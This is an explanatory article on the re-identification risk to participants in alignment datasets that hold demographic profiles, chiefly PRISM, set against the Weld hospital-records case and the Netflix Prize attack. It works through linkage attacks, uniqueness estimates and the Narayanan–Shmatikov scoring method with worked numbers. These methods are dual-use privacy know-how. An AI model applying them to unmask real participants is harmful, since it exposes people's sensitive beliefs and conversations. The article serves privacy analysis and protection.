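# Re-identification risk and privacy protection in alignment datasets with demographic profiles

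## What alignment datasets record about the people in them

An alignment dataset is a collection of human judgements of a language model's responses, often with the conversations themselves. Developers use it to train or test a model's behaviour. Since 2023, several research groups have released datasets that also include a profile of each participant who gave judgements. The profile may record age, gender, ethnicity, religion, country or politics, and a code links it to everything that person rated or wrote. Researchers can use this link to study whose preferences a model serves, and to fit models to groups or individuals. Anyone who downloads the files can also use it to work out who a participant is. Linking an unnamed record to the person it describes is called re-identification. Most protections against it remove or blur the details that made the data worth collecting.

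### How ratings become a reward model

A language model fresh from its training on internet text can continue a passage plausibly, but it does not reliably do what a user wants. Human feedback is the usual remedy. A participant sees two or more responses to the same prompt and picks the best one, or scores each. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, on many thousands of these judgements. It assigns a number r to any response, and the gap between two numbers predicts which response a person will prefer. In the most common version the prediction is

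P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

so that equal rewards mean even odds, and a gap of about 1.4 means odds of four to one. In the last step the developers adjust the language model until its responses earn higher rewards. (Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly.)

The formula has no term for who is choosing. Suppose two groups of equal size judge the same pair of responses, and A gets 80 per cent of one group's votes but 20 per cent of the other's. The pooled votes split evenly, so the reward model learns a gap of zero even though each group had a clear preference. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, use the same figures to show a worse case, in which a model that gives each group the other group's answers still matches the pooled total exactly.

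Nobody could check for this in the early datasets. Anthropic's HH ("helpful and harmless") dataset holds 169,352 comparisons from 115 participants. According to Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, it offers them only in aggregate, so a researcher cannot separate one participant's choices from another's. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, point out that 28 people, all living in the United States, supplied more than 80 per cent of the feedback. They object to pooling because values belong to a person in a setting, and an average over unnamed raters presents those raters' circumstances as universal. Wu and Bodhwani recommend that anyone building a benchmark keep each respondent's own record whenever licences and privacy allow. Analysts can still combine these records later, but they cannot recover them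 from an average.

### PRISM, field by field

PRISM is the fullest example of this approach. In November and December 2023, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. Each filled in a survey, and 1,396 then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, scoring every response on a slider from 1 to 100. They chose their own topics, but the instructions steered two thirds of the planned conversations towards personal values or local controversies, so the transcripts cover abortion, religion, immigration, disputes at work and intimate relationships.

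The release consists of open files: one with a row for each participant's survey, another with a row for each conversation, a third with a row for each scored response, and a fourth with technical notes on each text. They all use the same participant code, which the team derived from the person's Prolific worker ID, so anyone who recognises a participant in one file can find that participant's rows in the others.

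The survey file gives age in six bands, from 18–24 to 65 and over. Gender, employment, education, marital status and English proficiency come mostly from fixed lists, each with an option not to answer. For religion and ethnicity, the team let people answer in their own words because no preset list suits respondents from every part of the world. This produced 137 distinct strings for religion and 264 for ethnicity. The team then sorted the strings into broader categories for statistical work, but the release also includes the original wording. Even the broad categories can be small, with five participants counted as Hindu, three as Sikh and eight as Indigenous. The original answers can be much more detailed than the categories, and the longest one on religion is 112 characters.

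The codebook at the end of the paper lists the location fields:

- country of birth and country of residence, each with its international code and United Nations subregion
- a flag for whether the two countries are the same
- an adjusted region that treats the United Kingdom and the United States separately

No field records location more precisely than country. Country of birth can still single someone out, because 23 countries have exactly one participant each. The dataset also records the identifier of the Prolific study that recruited the person (there are 51), the country in which that study recruited, and the date and time the participant finished the survey, to the second. The 1,500 participants have 1,492 different finishing times. Each conversation also has a completion time, and both the survey and the conversations have durations in seconds. These times mean nothing without other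 records, but a finishing time is a nearly unique identifier for anyone who holds another log of the same event, as the recruiting platform might.

The survey also asked participants to write two to five sentences about their values, beliefs and "other things that are important to you", leaving out names, addresses and emails. These self-descriptions average 241 characters, and the longest has 1,547. A second text box asked how an AI system ought to behave, and one participant wrote 9,530 characters in it. After each conversation, participants commented on how it had gone. The survey also recorded what they used language models for, and 130 participants ticked medical guidance, 107 financial guidance and 98 advice on relationships. Participants used sliders to rate the importance of AI traits such as creativity and safety. Their answers formed 1,475 different combinations, so nearly every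 participant's set of ratings is unique in the file.

### What comparable datasets keep

Community Alignment, built by Zhang and colleagues at Meta, records fewer demographic details about each participant than PRISM but many more of their choices. Its 3,603 participants, in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, made 233,319 comparisons. The median participant completed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons, against 6 and 19 in PRISM, and one completed 249 conversations. For 44 per cent of comparisons, the participant also explained the choice in writing. The demographic breakdowns cover country, age in four bands, gender, ethnicity, education and political orientation, a sensitive field absent from PRISM's survey. They don't cover religion or marital status. The ethnic categories follow each country's available statistics and are sometimes very broad. Those for France are immigrant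 and non-immigrant, and those for India are Indo-Aryan, Dravidian and other. Zhang and colleagues collected a long record per person to support research on personalisation, but this also gives an outsider more behaviour to recognise under each participant's code.

DICES (2023) records several raters' judgements of whether each conversation is safe, along with the raters' demographic details. OpenAssistant (2023) contains chatbot conversations that people both wrote and rated. Kirk and colleagues note that its contributors could choose whether to give demographic details. For those who gave none, the privacy risk comes mainly from what they typed.

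More recent releases, several of which appear in Wu and Bodhwani's October 2026 inventory, vary in what they record about a person. Rushes contains 44,226 choices made by 8,167 users in unfolding stories, a little over five each on average. It identifies each user by a persistent code and has no breakdown by demographic group. PACT covers 200 people in five countries and separates what each person would choose from what that person thinks the local norm is. OvertonBench records the age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation of a representative American sample from Prolific.

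Unusually, *PLURAL* (2026) starts from existing survey records of people in 20 countries. For each respondent and each of 41 groups of questions, a language model uses the person's demographic profile and survey answers to write a scenario with a preferred and a rejected response. The profile is included to give the scenario a personal setting. The text is synthetic, but it may well contain details of a real respondent's life.

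| Dataset | Whose judgements | Profile | Material under each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 115 participants | None linked to choices | None; aggregate only |
| DICES | Several raters per conversation | Demographic details of raters | Safety judgements |
| OpenAssistant | People who wrote and rated conversations | Optional | Messages and ratings |
| PRISM | 1,500 participants born in 75 countries | Age band, gender, work, education, marital status, religion, ethnicity, English proficiency, countries of birth and residence | Median of 6 conversations and 19 comparisons; self-description; times to the second |
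| Community Alignment | 3,603 participants in five countries | Age band, gender, ethnicity, education, political orientation, country | Median of 26 conversations and 67 comparisons; written reasons for 44% of comparisons |
| Rushes | 8,167 users | No demographic groups | About five choices in sequence |
| PACT | 200 participants in five countries | Age, gender, country | Own choices and perceived norms |
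| *PLURAL* | Survey respondents in 20 countries | Sex, age, education, region and more | Synthetic preferences from up to 41 groups of questions |

### Identifiers, codes and anonymity

Privacy research distinguishes direct identifiers from quasi-identifiers. A direct identifier, such as a name, email address or phone number, is enough by itself to identify or contact one person. The Prolific worker ID behind PRISM's participant code is also a direct identifier for anyone with access to the platform's accounts. A quasi-identifier can identify someone only in combination with other details. Most of the PRISM survey consists of quasi-identifiers, such as age band, marital status, religion and country of birth, and the number of people who match a profile falls as more of these are combined.

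How far it shrinks in practice depends on auxiliary information, which is whatever an attacker knows about the target from outside the dataset. An attacker need not be a criminal or a specialist. A colleague knows roughly how old a person is, whether they are married and perhaps where they were born, and a stranger can get much of the same from a professional networking page. A field is a quasi-identifier only when an attacker has outside knowledge to match it against. PRISM's finishing times, for example, are very useful to someone with a log to compare them with, but useless to the colleague.

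People often confuse pseudonymisation with anonymisation. Pseudonymisation replaces names with codes while keeping each person's records together under one code. Anonymisation, a much stronger claim, changes the data so that nobody can reasonably identify the people in them. Kirk and colleagues describe PRISM's codes as pseudonymous and accept that a risk of re-identification remains, even though the terms of use forbid attempts. Community Alignment's instructions were to leave out personal details, with the stated goal of producing data that is "anonymous and cannot be traced back to any individual". Leaving out names is sensible but does not achieve that goal by itself. A dataset that keeps dozens of one person's choices together, alongside that person's age band and politics, is pseudonymised, and whether it is also anonymous depends on what outsiders know and can match to it.

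### Three kinds of disclosure

"Identifying someone" can mean different things, and a dataset that is safe in one sense may be unsafe in another.

The most familiar harm is identity disclosure, in which an attacker learns who a record belongs to. This would be serious in PRISM because an attacker who identified a colleague's row could use the same code to find that colleague's self-description and every question they asked a model about religion or a failing relationship.

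An attacker can also learn a sensitive fact about someone without finding their record, which is called attribute disclosure. For example, a manager might know that an employee took part, and that the employee's age, job status and country match four participants. If all four described themselves as non-religious, the manager learns that the employee is non-religious, even though the group hides which record is theirs.

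Finally, the fact that someone took part may itself reveal something about them (membership disclosure). This is often harmless for a general study of chatbots, but it would be less so for a dataset that recruited only patients with a certain illness. Knowing that someone took part also makes other inferences possible. The manager in the example had to know that the employee was in the data before inferring anything else from it. Membership is easier to guess when the recruitment pool is small. When Kirk and colleagues ran their study, Prolific had 389 workers in New Zealand who were fluent in English and had been born there, and the study recruited 77 people from New Zealand. Someone who knew that an acquaintance belonged to that pool could estimate the chance that they took part at roughly one in five without looking at the data.

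### PRISM's scan for personal information

Before releasing PRISM, Kirk and colleagues automatically checked all 106,554 of its texts for phone numbers and email addresses. They used a function from the open-source tool scrubadub that replaces any it finds, and they flagged each text that it changed. This flagged 1,111 texts, about 1 per cent, of which models had written 944 and participants 167. The team read all 167 participant texts and found no personal information in them. It did not review the 944 model responses, though it would have read the replies to any flagged prompt that did contain personal information.

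This is decent evidence that participants rarely put phone numbers or email addresses in their messages, but weaker evidence about personal information in general. The review covered only the flagged texts, so it shows how often the tool raised a false alarm but gives no estimate of what the tool missed in the other 38,016 participant texts. The tool also searched for a narrow range of information. A surname, an employer, a village or a rare diagnosis doesn't look like a phone number or an email address, so a message containing all four could go unflagged.

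The scan does not address the risk from quasi-identifiers. It covered only the free text, but running it on the demographic columns would not have helped, because it looks for direct identifiers, which are strings that a program can recognise wherever they occur. Twenty-one participants answered "widowed", for example, and that answer becomes revealing only when combined with a particular age band, religion and country of birth. Finding this risk requires counting how many people share a whole combination of answers, both in the dataset and outside it, which a tool that reads one text at a time does not do.

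The PRISM team considered combinations of attributes when sampling participants. In some countries Prolific had so few active workers that balancing the sample by gender would have compromised participants' privacy, so the team dropped that goal. The released survey file comes with no comparable check on combinations of answers. A participant who followed the instructions and never typed a name, an address or an email could still have given an age band, a marital status, a religion, an ethnicity and two countries.

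## How ordinary attributes combine to single a person out

Answers like these contain no names, so an attacker has to get them from somewhere else. The simplest method is a linkage attack, which needs two tables that describe some of the same people, one with sensitive details but no names and one with names. For each row in the first table, the attacker looks for rows in the second that have the same values in the columns both tables share, such as birth date and sex. If exactly one row matches, the attacker copies its name to the row in the first table.

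### The governor's hospital records

In the mid-1990s the Group Insurance Commission, which bought health insurance for Massachusetts state employees, held nearly a hundred fields on each medical visit by about 135,000 employees and relatives. It believed the data were anonymous, so it gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student in computer science at MIT, bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for twenty dollars. *k-anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) describes how the two files could be linked by ZIP code, birth date and sex, which both contained. The insurance file also held diagnoses, procedures and medications, and the voter list held names and addresses. Governor William Weld lived in Cambridge. Six people on the voter list had his birth date, three of them were men, and he was the only one of the three in his ZIP code.

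Weld's sex, ZIP code and birth date are not unusual individually, but together they single him out because each added attribute multiplies the number of possible combinations. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) calculates this number for Cambridge. Two sexes, five ZIP codes and a century of birth dates give 365,000 combinations, while the voter list had only 54,805 people.

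### How many Americans are unique

A person is population-unique if nobody else in the population has the same combination of attributes. Using summary tables from the 1990 census, Sweeney estimated that ZIP code, sex and full birth date made 87 per cent of Americans unique, or 216 million of 248 million. The estimate was 53 per cent with town in place of ZIP code, and 18 per cent with county.

The 87 per cent became famous, but it is probably too high. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation and got 61 per cent for 1990 and 63 per cent for 2000. The census does not publish exact birth dates, so Golle started from the number of people of each sex and age in each ZIP code and assumed that births fall evenly across the year. If n people share a sex, a year of birth and a ZIP code, the chance that any one of them has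 a birthday to himself or herself is

(364/365)^(n−1)

This gives 76 per cent when n is 100 but only 6 per cent when it is 1,000, which is why people of about 20 in university towns are so hard to single out. Golle could not explain the gap between his figure and Sweeney's because her paper gave too little detail about its method. He suspected that part of the gap came from the 1990 tables, since the complete count could not be searched by ZIP code and the smaller file that could be searched grouped ages into five-year intervals. His figure, which still covers a majority of Americans, is the better one to use because his paper gives all the steps needed to reproduce it.

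Most of the risk comes from the exact day of birth. Golle found that the share of people who are unique falls from 63 per cent to 4.2 per cent when only the month and year of birth are known, and to 0.2 per cent when only the year is known. PRISM gives an age band and a country, which are even coarser, so age, gender and place alone identify almost nobody in it, and the risk comes from its other columns.

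### Why Weld was an easy target

Weld had collapsed on stage at a degree ceremony in May 1996. Local television showed the footage repeatedly, and newspapers reported his hospital, tests and diagnosis of influenza. Barth-Jones (2012) argues in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* that anyone with the insurance file could have found him from the news reports alone, without a voter list. The attacker also knew that Weld was a state employee, had been in hospital and was registered to vote, but would have had to guess all three for an ordinary resident of Cambridge.

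Barth-Jones's more general objection is that the voter list covered only 55 per cent of Cambridge's roughly 99,400 residents. The only man on the list with a particular birth date and ZIP code may share both with someone who never registered, and the match then has at best a 50 per cent chance of being correct. About 174 men of Weld's age lived in his ZIP code, so Golle's formula gives a 62 per cent chance that none of the others had his birthday. With a lower estimate of 150 men, the chance is 66 per cent. Barth-Jones concludes that the voter list alone supported the match with at best about two-thirds confidence.

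This calculation understates the strength of the match because it counts all 174 men, although the list had already shown that no other registered man in the ZIP code shared Weld's birth date. Only an unregistered man could still have shared it. If 35 per cent of the 174 were unregistered, which is Barth-Jones's figure for adults across the city, about 61 men remain, and the chance that none of them shares the birthday is about 85 per cent. The general objection still holds. Barth-Jones estimates that only about 29,000 residents, or 29 per cent of the city, were both registered and likely to be unique, and an attacker could have matched them only if they were also in the insurance file.

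### An invented participant in PRISM

An alignment dataset covers a far smaller part of the population than the Cambridge voter list did. A participant is sample-unique if nobody else in the dataset has the same combination of attributes. Sample uniqueness is much more common than population uniqueness, and much less informative about re-identification risk.

To estimate how many participants fit a profile, multiply the size of the sample by the share of participants who have each attribute:

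expected matches = N × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ

Consider an invented person who was born in the United States, is 65 or over, is widowed and is Jewish. According to Kirk and colleagues, 338 of PRISM's 1,500 participants were born in the United States, 106 were 65 or over, 21 were widowed and 42 were Jewish. The expected number who are all four is

1,500 × 0.225 × 0.071 × 0.014 × 0.028 ≈ 0.01

A sample with these shares would usually contain nobody with all four attributes. But if one participant does have all four, there is about a 99 per cent chance that none of the other 1,499 does, which would make that participant sample-unique even though 21 people have the rarest of the four.

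The multiplication assumes that the attributes are independent, which is plainly wrong for age and widowhood. In the extreme case where all 21 widowed participants were 65 or over, the age condition would exclude none of them, and the expected number of matches would rise to 21 × 0.225 × 0.028, or about 0.13, fourteen times the first estimate. Religion and country of birth are also related, but ignoring that probably makes the estimate too high. PRISM had 61 participants living in Israel, and if many of the 42 Jewish participants were among them, fewer Jewish participants were born in the United States than the formula assumes.

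How these errors balance cannot be determined from the published totals, which are compatible with any number of matches from none to 21, the size of the smallest group. Finding the true number requires counting rows in the survey file. The conclusion about sample uniqueness is still fairly robust, because even with 0.13 expected matches, a participant who fits the profile has about an 88 per cent chance of being the only one.

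### From a unique row to a name

Being the only match in the file is not enough to identify this person. Even if only one American adult in 10,000 were a Jewish widow or widower aged 65 or over, which is surely an underestimate, there would be more than 20,000 of them, and the row could belong to any one.

Let f be the number of participants who fit the profile and F the number of people in the population who fit it. For an attacker who knows that the target took part, the chance of attaching the right row to the target is

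risk = 1 / f

For an attacker who does not know this, and if everyone who fits was equally likely to take part, the chance that a matching row is the target's is

risk = 1 / F

The second formula does not contain f, so being the only match in the file gives the participant's row no extra value to this attacker. Between these two cases lies an attacker who knows that the target belongs to the pool from which the researchers recruited. Kirk and colleagues report that Prolific had 36,205 fluent English speakers who had been born in the United States and lived there. At one in 10,000, about four of them would fit the profile. (Prolific's workers tend to be young, so the real number could be lower.)

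| What the attacker knows about the target | Whose row it could be | How many fit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American adult | Any American adult who fits | More than 20,000 | Below 1 in 20,000 |
| An American who works on Prolific | Any eligible worker who fits | About 4 | About 1 in 4 |
| Took part in PRISM | Any participant who fits | 1 | Near certainty |

The attributes are the same in every row of the table. The risk rises from negligible to almost complete because of one extra fact, which is that the person took part in the study. Learning this takes no technical skill, since a participant may have told a friend about a paid study of chatbots.

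The match in the last row is only a "near certainty" because the attacker's information may disagree with the participant's answers. Barth-Jones points out that people move, records contain errors and different files code the same fact differently. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues used Prolific's details to screen for people who lived in the country where they were born, yet 179 participants gave different countries of birth and residence in the survey. An attacker who relied on Prolific's details for those people would have searched for the wrong combination.

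### Estimating whether a match is right

Some statisticians and companies argue that sampling alone protects people. They reason that an attacker who finds one matching row can never be sure that nobody outside the sample fits equally well, so the person can plausibly deny that the row is theirs. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) tested this argument in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* by calculating how likely a given match is to be correct.

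Their model uses the sample to estimate p, the probability that a randomly chosen person has a particular profile. It learns how common each answer is and how strongly each pair of attributes goes together, using a statistical tool called a Gaussian copula that treats the two separately. This avoids the independence error in the PRISM example. For a population of n people, two results follow:

uniqueness = (1 − p)^(n−1)

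correctness = (1 − (1 − p)^n) / (n × p)

Uniqueness is the chance that nobody else fits the profile, while correctness is the chance that a match is right. Correctness is higher because an attacker who faces two candidates still guesses correctly half the time. As before, n × p is the expected number of matches. Correctness is close to 1 when n × p is far below 1, and close to 1/F when n × p is large. The two attackers in the PRISM example differ only in n, which is 1,500 for one and the adult population of the United States for the other.

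The model gives a 58 per cent chance that Weld's combination of ZIP code, birth date and sex was unique, and a 77 per cent chance that a match on those attributes was correct. If the insurance file had also recorded that he had five children, the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8 per cent.

Rocher and colleagues tested the model on 210 populations that they built from census and survey data. With data on only 1 per cent of the people, the model estimated the share who were unique with an average error of 4.1 percentage points. Of the people it rated more than 95 per cent likely to be unique, about one in fifteen were not. The paper's best-known claim is that 15 demographic attributes would be enough to re-identify 99.98 per cent of Americans correctly in any dataset. They calculated this figure using the population of Massachusetts, so applying it to the whole country is an extrapolation,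 though a modest one with so many attributes.

These results answer the argument from sampling well. If a profile is unique in the population, a row that matches it belongs to the target however small the sample, and the match itself proves that the target took part. But the 99.98 per cent figure applies to an attacker who already knows all 15 attributes, exactly as the dataset records them, about someone who is in it, so it is not the chance that an attack on a random American will succeed. Powar and Beresford (2023), in *SoK*, a survey that classifies 94 attacks on datasets, note that a match depends on showing that the target is in both files. They also distinguish an attacker who is after a particular person from one who would settle for identifying anyone. The second can start with the rarest combinations in the file, so an average over all participants understates the risk to those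 with the most unusual profiles.

Other researchers have built these uncertainties into their tests. *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* describes a simulated attack on a dataset of insurance claims released for a competition. The attacker picked a patient at random from the wider population, without knowing whether that patient was in the release, and tried to find a match. The researchers ran this 10,000 times and took the average success rate as the risk. *Measuring re-identification risk using a synthetic estimator to enable data sharing* instead considers an attacker who picks a row and looks for the person it describes. Its method generates an artificial population from the sample, draws a new sample from that population and counts how often a match between the two is correct.

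### How success falls as the crowd grows

A method that identifies people reliably among a hundred may fail among a million, because there are more wrong candidates. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, offer a way to forecast how accuracy falls as the population grows. They sort people into groups whose members look identical to the attacker. Each member of a group of four has a one in four chance of being matched correctly, and someone alone in a group is always matched correctly. Overall accuracy is the average of these chances across everyone.

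Two numbers then determine the curve: the entropy of the attacker's information, which measures how well that information distinguishes people on average, and a measure of how much of the population falls into very small groups. An analyst can fit both to results from small experiments and use them to forecast accuracy in a larger crowd. In the paper's example, a technique that is right 99 per cent of the time among 100 people and 80 per cent among 1,000 would be right only about 21 per cent of the time among 10,000. A straight line through the first two points, with crowd size on a logarithmic scale, would have predicted about 61 per cent.

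Across 476 such curves, forecasts for a group ten times larger had a typical error of about 5 percentage points. The curves cover matching by shopping baskets, phone records and writing style as well as by demographic columns. For the less exact kinds of matching, the formula has no theoretical guarantee, and its only support is how well it fits the data.

The law is a reason to distrust any re-identification rate reported without the number of candidates. An experiment that matches people within PRISM is weak evidence of how easily they could be found among all Prolific workers, and even weaker evidence of how easily they could be found in a whole country. If an attacker knows that the target took part, however, the 1,500 participants are the right set of candidates.

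### Two attacks with checked answers

Estimates of uniqueness assume a complete register and perfect data. In a few tests, researchers have instead proposed names and asked the data's owner whether the names were correct. Such tests need to measure both precision (the share of the attacker's named matches that are correct) and recall (the share of all targets whom the attacker correctly matches).

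One re-identification attempt targeted the Personal Genome Project, which publishes DNA and health profiles of volunteers. Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, reports that Sweeney's team reviewed 1,130 profiles and found about 579 with a ZIP code, birth date and sex. The team used voter lists and other public records to put names to 241 of these. The project confirmed that 97 per cent of the names were right if nicknames counted, and AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, a page from Sweeney's laboratory, gives a range of 84 to 97 per cent. The team therefore correctly named between 35 and 40 per cent of the 579, well below even Golle's estimate of the share of Americans who are unique on the same three attributes.

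In the other test, which Barth-Jones describes, re-identification almost completely failed. In 2011 a US government health agency gave a team of statisticians about 15,000 hospital records of Hispanic patients. The records left out the day and month of birth and shortened the ZIP code to three digits, as a US health privacy rule requires. The team bought a commercial database of named people, which was more complete than a voter list, and proposed matches for the hospital system to check. Two matches were correct, so the team had re-identified 0.013 per cent of the records.

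Most of the difference comes from how detailed the shared columns were. Under the rule, 7,299 other people would have had the same age, sex and shortened ZIP code as Weld. Neither result is an estimate of how often hostile attackers succeed, since attackers have no reason to submit their matches for checking. The failed test also covers only one kind of attack, a bulk comparison with a purchased list.

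That kind of attack would probably fail against PRISM too. Its age bands and countries are too coarse to single anyone out on a purchased list, and such a list is much less likely to include religion or whether someone is widowed. Relatives, colleagues and neighbours often know both, and if they also know that the person took part, they do not need a second file to find that person's record.

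## How the Netflix Prize attack matched rating histories

Someone who doesn't know a participant's religion or marital status may still know a few of their likes and dislikes. The best-known test of whether tastes alone can identify people used data from a film recommendation contest. On 2 October 2006, Netflix offered a million dollars for an algorithm that predicted its subscribers' ratings better than its own. It gave contestants 100,480,507 ratings that 480,189 subscribers had made between December 1999 and December 2005. Each entry held a subscriber number, a film, a score of one to five stars and a date. The file had no names, addresses or demographic details.

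Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that an outsider could identify subscribers' records in the Netflix data while knowing far less than all of their ratings and dates. Netflix had assured the public that the release was safe. It said it had removed everything that identified a customer, released less than a tenth of its data and altered some of what it released, so that even subscribers who knew all their own ratings and dates "probably couldn't identify them reliably". Narayanan and Shmatikov also found little sign of the alterations. When two acquaintances gave them their real rating histories, 1 of 306 ratings differed from the released version in one case and 5 of 229 in the other. Heavier alteration would have hidden people better but damaged the patterns that contestants needed.

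### Why film histories are distinctive

The average subscriber in the file had rated about 209 of its 17,770 films, or just over 1 per cent. Data like these are sparse, meaning that each person has values for only a tiny share of the items, and two people seldom have the same ones. Narayanan and Shmatikov measured the overlap between two subscribers by dividing the number of films both had rated by the number at least one of them had rated. Most subscribers had no overlap above one half with anyone else in the file, even when star ratings and dates were ignored.

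Obscure films account for much of this. Almost everyone rates a few blockbusters, but 90 per cent of subscribers had rated at least five films outside the 500 most popular, and 80 per cent had rated at least ten.

A short calculation shows why an attacker needs so few films. Suppose that any other record agrees with the target's on at most a share a of the target's films, and that the attacker knows m of those films, picked at random. A wrong record then fits all m with a probability of at most aᵐ. In a file of N records,

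chance of any false match ≤ N × aᵐ

If a is 0.1, eight films bring this chance below 1 per cent among Netflix's 480,189 subscribers. In a file of 1,500 people, the size of PRISM, it would still take six. The number of films required grows only with the logarithm of N, so a bigger file gives its members little extra protection.

### Scoring the candidates

This calculation assumes that everything the attacker knows is correct. Real knowledge is vaguer, so Narayanan and Shmatikov used a method that tolerates mistakes. It gives every record in the file a score for how well it fits the attacker's information:

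score = Σ wᵢ × (e^(−|difference in stars| / 1.5) + e^(−|difference in days| / 30))

wᵢ = 1 / log nᵢ

The sum runs over the films the attacker knows about, and nᵢ is the number of subscribers who rated film i. An exact match on stars earns one point before weighting, and so does an exact match on the date. Both decay smoothly as the error grows, and a film missing from the candidate's record earns nothing. The weight w is larger for rare films, because a match on one of them is less likely to be a coincidence. (The published formula lacks the minus signs and absolute values. Read literally, it would reward a candidate for giving a film fewer stars than the attacker expected, so the exponents are almost certainly meant as distances.)

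The algorithm accepts the highest-scoring record as a match only if its score is far enough above the second-highest. The attacker subtracts the second-highest score from the highest and divides the difference by the standard deviation of all the scores. Narayanan and Shmatikov call the result the eccentricity, and if it is below 1.5, the algorithm reports no match.

Consider an invented attacker who knows roughly how a colleague rated three films, and when. Two records in the file look promising:

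| Film | Subscribers who rated it | Weight | Record A is off by | A's points | Record B is off by | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockbuster | 100,000 | 0.087 | 1 star, 7 days | 0.11 | Nothing | 0.17 |
| Lesser-known drama | 1,000 | 0.145 | 0 stars, 3 days | 0.28 | 0 stars, 10 days | 0.25 |
| Obscure documentary | 50 | 0.256 | 0 stars, 9 days | 0.44 | Not rated | 0 |
| Total | | | | 0.83 | | 0.42 |

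Suppose the standard deviation of the scores is 0.025, which is small because about four in five subscribers have rated none of these films and score zero. Record A then leads by about 16 standard deviations, so the algorithm accepts it. If the attacker had not known about the documentary, B would have been slightly ahead, at 0.42 to 0.39. That gap is less than 1.5 standard deviations, so the algorithm would have returned no match instead of wrongly choosing B.

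### How little knowledge was enough

Narayanan and Shmatikov tested the method by simulation. They picked a subscriber at random, copied a few ratings from that subscriber's record, added errors, and ran the algorithm to find the original record.

| What the attacker knows | Subscribers singled out |
|---|---|
| 2 ratings, with dates accurate to 3 days | 68% |
| 8 ratings, 2 of them possibly wrong, with dates accurate to 14 days | 99% |
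| 8 films outside the 500 most popular, 2 of them possibly wrong, with no dates | 84% |

Even when two ratings were not enough to identify the target, they typically left the equivalent of about eight equally likely candidates. Other rough knowledge can then help rule some out. In some simulations, knowing how many films the target had rated, to within 50 per cent, more than doubled the chance of success.

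For the much smaller attack on real people, Narayanan and Shmatikov collected public ratings from a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people review films, often under their own names. They kept the sample small because IMDb's terms restricted automated collection. The algorithm found convincing matches for two of these users, with eccentricities of about 28 and 15. One match relied mainly on star ratings and the other mainly on dates.

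The 99 per cent figure comes from the simulations, which measure how many subscribers an attacker could find with a given amount of knowledge. The two people were found in the IMDb test, which shows that public sources sometimes supply that knowledge. Narayanan and Shmatikov call the test a proof of concept and draw no conclusion from it about what share of IMDb users they could have found.

### Objections to the attack

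Few people are likely to know eight of someone else's film ratings, let alone the dates. Narayanan and Shmatikov argue that a chat at work about favourite films could supply enough information, especially if some are obscure, and that blogs and web searches could supply more. This is plausible for titles and opinions, but a colleague would rarely know the dates. The 84 per cent figure is therefore a better guide to what a colleague could do, while the results with dates are more relevant to an attacker with records from another website. Narayanan and Shmatikov also argue that a release should not be judged by the risk to the average subscriber, since it is unsafe if it exposes anyone at all.

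Hardly any file of individual records could meet that standard, because a friend might know enough to identify someone's record. Looking back a decade later in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) argued that data holders should have to prove that nobody can link their data to individuals, rather than critics having to prove that somebody can. This would shift the burden of proof, but it doesn't settle how often real attackers have the necessary knowledge.

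The attack could also falsely match an IMDb user who was never in the Netflix file to a subscriber who was, because a Netflix record lists only the films a person rated there, which may be far fewer than the films that person saw. To test for this, Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted the target's record and ran the search again, and the algorithm usually reported correctly that the target was missing. But their clues came from Netflix's data, so the test did not reproduce the differences between the two websites. They also could not check the two IMDb matches against the truth. Coincidence is unlikely to explain gaps of 28 and 15 standard deviations, particularly as the gap was 2 or less for nearly all the other IMDb users. Still, a gap of 2 exceeds the threshold of 1.5 used in the simulations, which suggests that an attacker with noisy real-world clues should require a much wider margin.

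Film ratings can reveal sensitive information, although some people doubted that they were worth protecting. One of the two matched records included strong opinions on political documentaries and ratings of films about Jesus, none of which the person had posted on IMDb. Narayanan and Shmatikov add that the harm can continue beyond the original file. Once someone has linked a person's rating history to their name, that person can't safely mention the same films under a new pseudonym, because someone could trace the mention back to them.

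### The lawsuit and the cancelled contest

Narayanan and Shmatikov circulated a first draft of their paper two weeks after Netflix released the data. Netflix dismissed their claims as "absolutely without merit", according to *An open letter to Netflix from the authors of the de-anonymization paper* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2010). In August 2009 Netflix announced a second contest, with data that would include subscribers' ages, genders and ZIP codes as well as their film choices. Paul Ohm, a law professor, urged the company to cancel it in *Netflix's Impending (But Still Avoidable) Multi-Million Dollar Privacy Blunder*, a post on Princeton CITP's technology policy blog. He did not blame Netflix for the first release, since the re-identification result had surprised even experts, but he thought the company had no such excuse for a second.

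Ohm estimated that age, gender and ZIP code would narrow many subscribers down to a few hundred people at most. Combining demographics with rating histories therefore makes re-identification easier than either would alone. By the earlier calculation, an attacker with 300 candidates instead of 480,189 would need to know five films instead of eight. PRISM and Community Alignment combine the same two kinds of data as the cancelled file, although their locations are much coarser.

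Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, contacted Netflix in October 2009. Bloomberg Law's *Consumers Allege Netflix Failed to Protect ‘Anonymized’ Data, Violated Privacy Policies* (2010) reports that a group of subscribers sued on 17 December. One plaintiff, a lesbian mother from Ohio, sued anonymously because she did not want to publicise her interest in gay and lesbian films. The plaintiffs relied partly on a federal law that protects video rental records. They sought at least $2,500 per class member, according to Courthouse News Service's *Class Accuses Netflix of Willful Data Breach*. Damages for everyone in the file would have totalled about $1.2 billion.

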